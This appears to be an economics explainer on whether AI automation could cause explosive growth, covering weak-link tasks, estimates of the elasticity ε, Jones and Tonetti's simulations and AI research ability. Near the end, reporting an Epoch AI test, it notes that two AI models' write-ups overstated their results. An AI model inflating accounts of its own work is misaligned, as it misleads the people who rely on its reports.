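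Suppose the interest rate is 5%, q is 1.2, λ is 0.2 with the workforce set to 1, and the exponent in the production function is one half. If new technologies take ten years to arrive on average, 75% of workers do research during the second step, and growth is 1.1% a year. If they arrive instantly, only 43% of workers do research, but growth rises to 1.6% because there is no longer a wait for the next technology. AI discourages human research here, but growth does not stop. The paper's result would require the old patent to become worthless as soon as the new technology appeared, before anyone had used it.

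Aghion and colleagues note that if AI can also do the second step, human inventors no longer need to be rewarded, and growth can explode again. They also note that if speeding up the first step costs money, nobody would pay for it once human research had stopped, so AI would never reach the speed that ends growth. But they add that a very advanced AI might make the first step almost free.

The concern about incentives does not depend on this appendix. Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of creative destruction treat capital as the only input to research, yet do not predict explosive growth. In these models, investors stop funding research when they expect the next innovation to arrive before they can recover their costs. Automating research does not remove that limit, because someone still has to pay for the machines.

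## How tightly do the remaining tasks hold growth back?

Aghion, Jones and Jones's last objection to an explosion is that physical limits may keep some tasks as weak links even after machines have taken over every task. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the 1940s, while power plants have improved only modestly. Electricity is essential, and even a superintelligence could not get more energy out of a fuel than the fuel contains.

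This limits how good machines can become, but not how many an economy can build. In the earlier example with fully automated production, output grew by 16% a year even though technology did not improve, because machines produced more machines. Limits on efficiency would rule out infinite output but allow growth eight times as fast as today's until land, fuel or something else ran short.

For the next few decades, the tasks that people still do probably matter more. A formula shows how much they hold back.

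### What infinite output would be worth

Suppose machines began to do certain tasks in unlimited amounts. Let s be the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand, and leave the workers and machines on every other task where they are. In the production function, each group of tasks adds a term to Y^ρ, and its share of that total equals its share of spending. The other tasks therefore contribute (1−s)·Y^ρ. As the output of the automated tasks becomes infinite, their own term shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. This leaves

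(new Y)^ρ = (1−s)·Y^ρ, so new Y = (1−s)^(1/ρ)·Y.

When ε is one half, ρ is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the example of software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would make Americans only 2% richer. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
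|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 160,000 |

Software hardly matters in any column, but for larger shares the elasticity makes a large difference. In one case in Jones's published essay, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That matches an elasticity (ε) of 0.2. With an ε of 0.8, the same technology would make the economy 16 times as large.

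The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where cognitive labour, which accounts for a third of GDP and half of all wages, becomes unlimited. With ε at 0.3, output rises by about 19% if nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, those jobs would have twice as many workers and output would rise by 48%. Retraining takes time, so the formula is a better guide to the first few years than to the long run.

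### The evidence on ε

Most of the evidence concerns how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, who review many studies and argue for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two newer estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on ε. When wages rise, firms can buy less of the tasks that people do or give some of those tasks to machines. The estimates may include both responses, but ε covers only the first.

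Computers provide a more direct test. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept getting cheaper. If ε is below one, the share should fall as computing gets cheaper. The earlier rise fits this less well, and computers are only one input.

Other evidence is less clear. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, note that published estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from below one to above one, including some based on how employers substitute between occupations. They choose 0.5. All these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and prices. The formula assumes the same number applies when some tasks cost almost nothing, a situation nobody has observed across a large part of an economy.

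### Dating automation with ChatGPT

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, machines and workers can each do any task, but with different productivity, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first but benefits later, because machines improve faster than people.

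Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in an industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

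Jones and Tonetti combine these figures with official data on output, wages and capital. They find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the March 2026 draft, they estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Productivity growth here means the part of growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. Most of it would have been lost because machines would have become extremely good at only a third of the tasks, and the other two thirds would have held output back.

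The loss is smaller in particular industries. Stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced later productivity growth by half in retail and software, and by only a fifth in computer manufacturing.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's dates. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. The results also depend on the assumed elasticity, ε. The loss is at least 57% when ε is 0.1, but 134% when ε is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti had put the loss at essentially all productivity growth, and they warned that their reliance on ChatGPT was the weak point in their results.

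### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper uses these measurements in simulations. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks. Ideas get harder to find, with φ set to −2.

In the March draft, if automation follows past patterns, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

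The figures have changed with each version. The January draft put the gain in 2060 at 19% in the case based on past patterns. Jones's slides from May show growth reaching 13% in the computer case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says growth reaches that rate by 2040 and quotes an ε of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The gradual start has changed less than the numbers across these versions.

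Whether some tasks will always need people makes surprisingly little difference to growth this century. In the case based on past patterns, the path where people permanently keep 3% of tasks is indistinguishable for about 75 years from the path where machines eventually do everything. On the first path, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, while on the second it explodes.

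Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between ideas and automation in one number. As with the loop strength γ, growth can explode only if this number is above one. It is about 2 in the computer case and 0.95 in the case based on past patterns. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but the economy would approach that rate very slowly.

An approximate version of their formula for the second case is

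(0.5% + 1.7%/(1−ε)) / 3%.

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, 1.7% is the share of remaining tasks automated each year and 3% is total growth, including population growth. An ε of 0.3 gives roughly one. With the other numbers unchanged, an ε of 0.5 gives 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if automation continued as it has in the past. The mild long-run result therefore depends on an elasticity at the low end of the estimates.

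### Could automation speed up enough?

In these simulations, every new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on the weak links. The model's earlier example with two groups of tasks supports this objection. The weak link received 99% of spending once the other group's output had risen to 100, so anyone who could improve it would have had a huge market. But the remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, in which case extra research might only partly make up for the difficulty.

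Coey also suggests that the model include digital workers, which an economy could produce by investing in AI. But in the model they would be another kind of capital. They would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that existing machines cannot, so including them does not show how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

Coey also criticizes Jones and Tonetti for treating all ideas as a single stock, so AI has no way to improve itself separately from the rest of technology. AI might also change φ by helping researchers find and combine earlier work, but the model takes φ from human research and keeps it fixed.

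Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate different kinds of research. Better software can help people design chips, and better chips can help people develop software. Higher output also pays for more research of both kinds. Their condition for an explosion is that these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns to research, so neither industry has to explode on its own. Suppose 1% better chips eventually led to 0.8% better software, and 1% better software led to 1.5% better chips. Each round would then be 1.2 times as large as the one before.

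In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that weak links do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

Speed also matters in Aghion and colleagues' steady case, where growth rises only if automation speeds up, and only as far as the economy can build the machines to match. Davidson and colleagues' simulation does not predict when an explosion will start, because its six years begin only once AI has fully automated software research.

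The blogger at Bayesian Investor expects the pace to rise very soon, with robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blogger also argues that ε matters less once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. This is a good point, because machines can build power plants but cannot produce more people.

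The argument is weaker for tasks such as caring for people with dementia, which the blogger thinks may resist automation but are not needed for industrial growth. Families still spend money on these tasks, so Baumol's cost disease would still hold back GDP growth.

The evidence on robots is also thinner than the evidence on AI's cognitive work. The blogger cites rapid progress on benchmarks and some demonstrations of dexterous robots, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a US government competition for them in 2005. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and Jones notes that there are more radiologists today, at higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

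### Growth of 5% or 15%

Disagreement about the pace of automation leads to very different forecasts for the near future. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They do not doubt the technology, and they agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Their argument is that double-digit growth requires several things to happen together:

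- Firms across the economy automate quickly.
- People keep spending heavily on the products of automated work.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending restates the weak-link argument. The condition about cyberattacks fits Jones's warning that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. Breaking one link can stop everything that depends on it, even though improving one link adds little to output.

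Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. At 4.7% a year, income doubles in 15 years, and at 16.6% it grows tenfold. The comparison is a useful check on intuition and makes double-digit growth sound less plausible, but it provides no evidence about AI. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14%, so the bet does not test their 4–5% baseline.

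Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, show how growth could reach 15% by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026. Anthropic would benefit from the rapid spread of AI in the paper's extreme scenario, but the paper gives no probability for that scenario and also presents two slower ones.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with a world without AI |
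|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

The extreme case assumes that AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which means automating very roughly 15% of the remaining cognitive work each year. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate is 1.7% of all remaining tasks a year. Some displaced workers find jobs in other occupations, where wages are 34% higher than without AI. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

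The assumed pace of automation explains most of the difference from Jones and Tonetti's slow case. Both papers set ε below one, though Korinek and colleagues use the higher value, 0.5. Even unlimited output of some tasks could not produce such rapid growth if automation arrived slowly. The Korinek model stops in 2030, so it does not show whether 15% growth could last.

Faster research contributes very little to this result. It raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, and the model includes no rapid progress in robotics. The extreme scenario therefore suggests that double-digit growth can occur for a short period without the explosive technological progress that Moll and Imas list as a requirement. Sustaining that growth would be harder once AI had taken over most of the cognitive work it could do.

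Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. How much they leave out depends on how much research AI can do by itself.

### How much research can AI do?

By late 2026, AI could already do a great deal in mathematics. About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026), though a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. In October, an internal Anthropic model found, without human input, the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science (Anthropic, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, October 2026). The algorithm disproved a hypothesis on which researchers had based many other results.

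AI did much worse at improving AI. The research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already had information about the human method.

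We can't judge how well AI does research in general from one task, and Epoch AI's main test did not use the newest models. But the contrast with mathematics is plausibly due to how quickly ideas can be tested. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so thousands of agents can try different ideas and discard the failures. Testing a training method means training models, which takes time and scarce chips. Medicine and engineering often need even slower experiments.

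The formula for infinite output also applies to research. Suppose half of research spending goes to cognitive work that AI makes unlimited, while the amount of experimental work stays the same. With ε at one half, effective research effort doubles. If φ is −2, the stock of ideas is eventually 26% larger than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate does not change. To raise growth permanently, AI would also have to keep speeding up the experiments.
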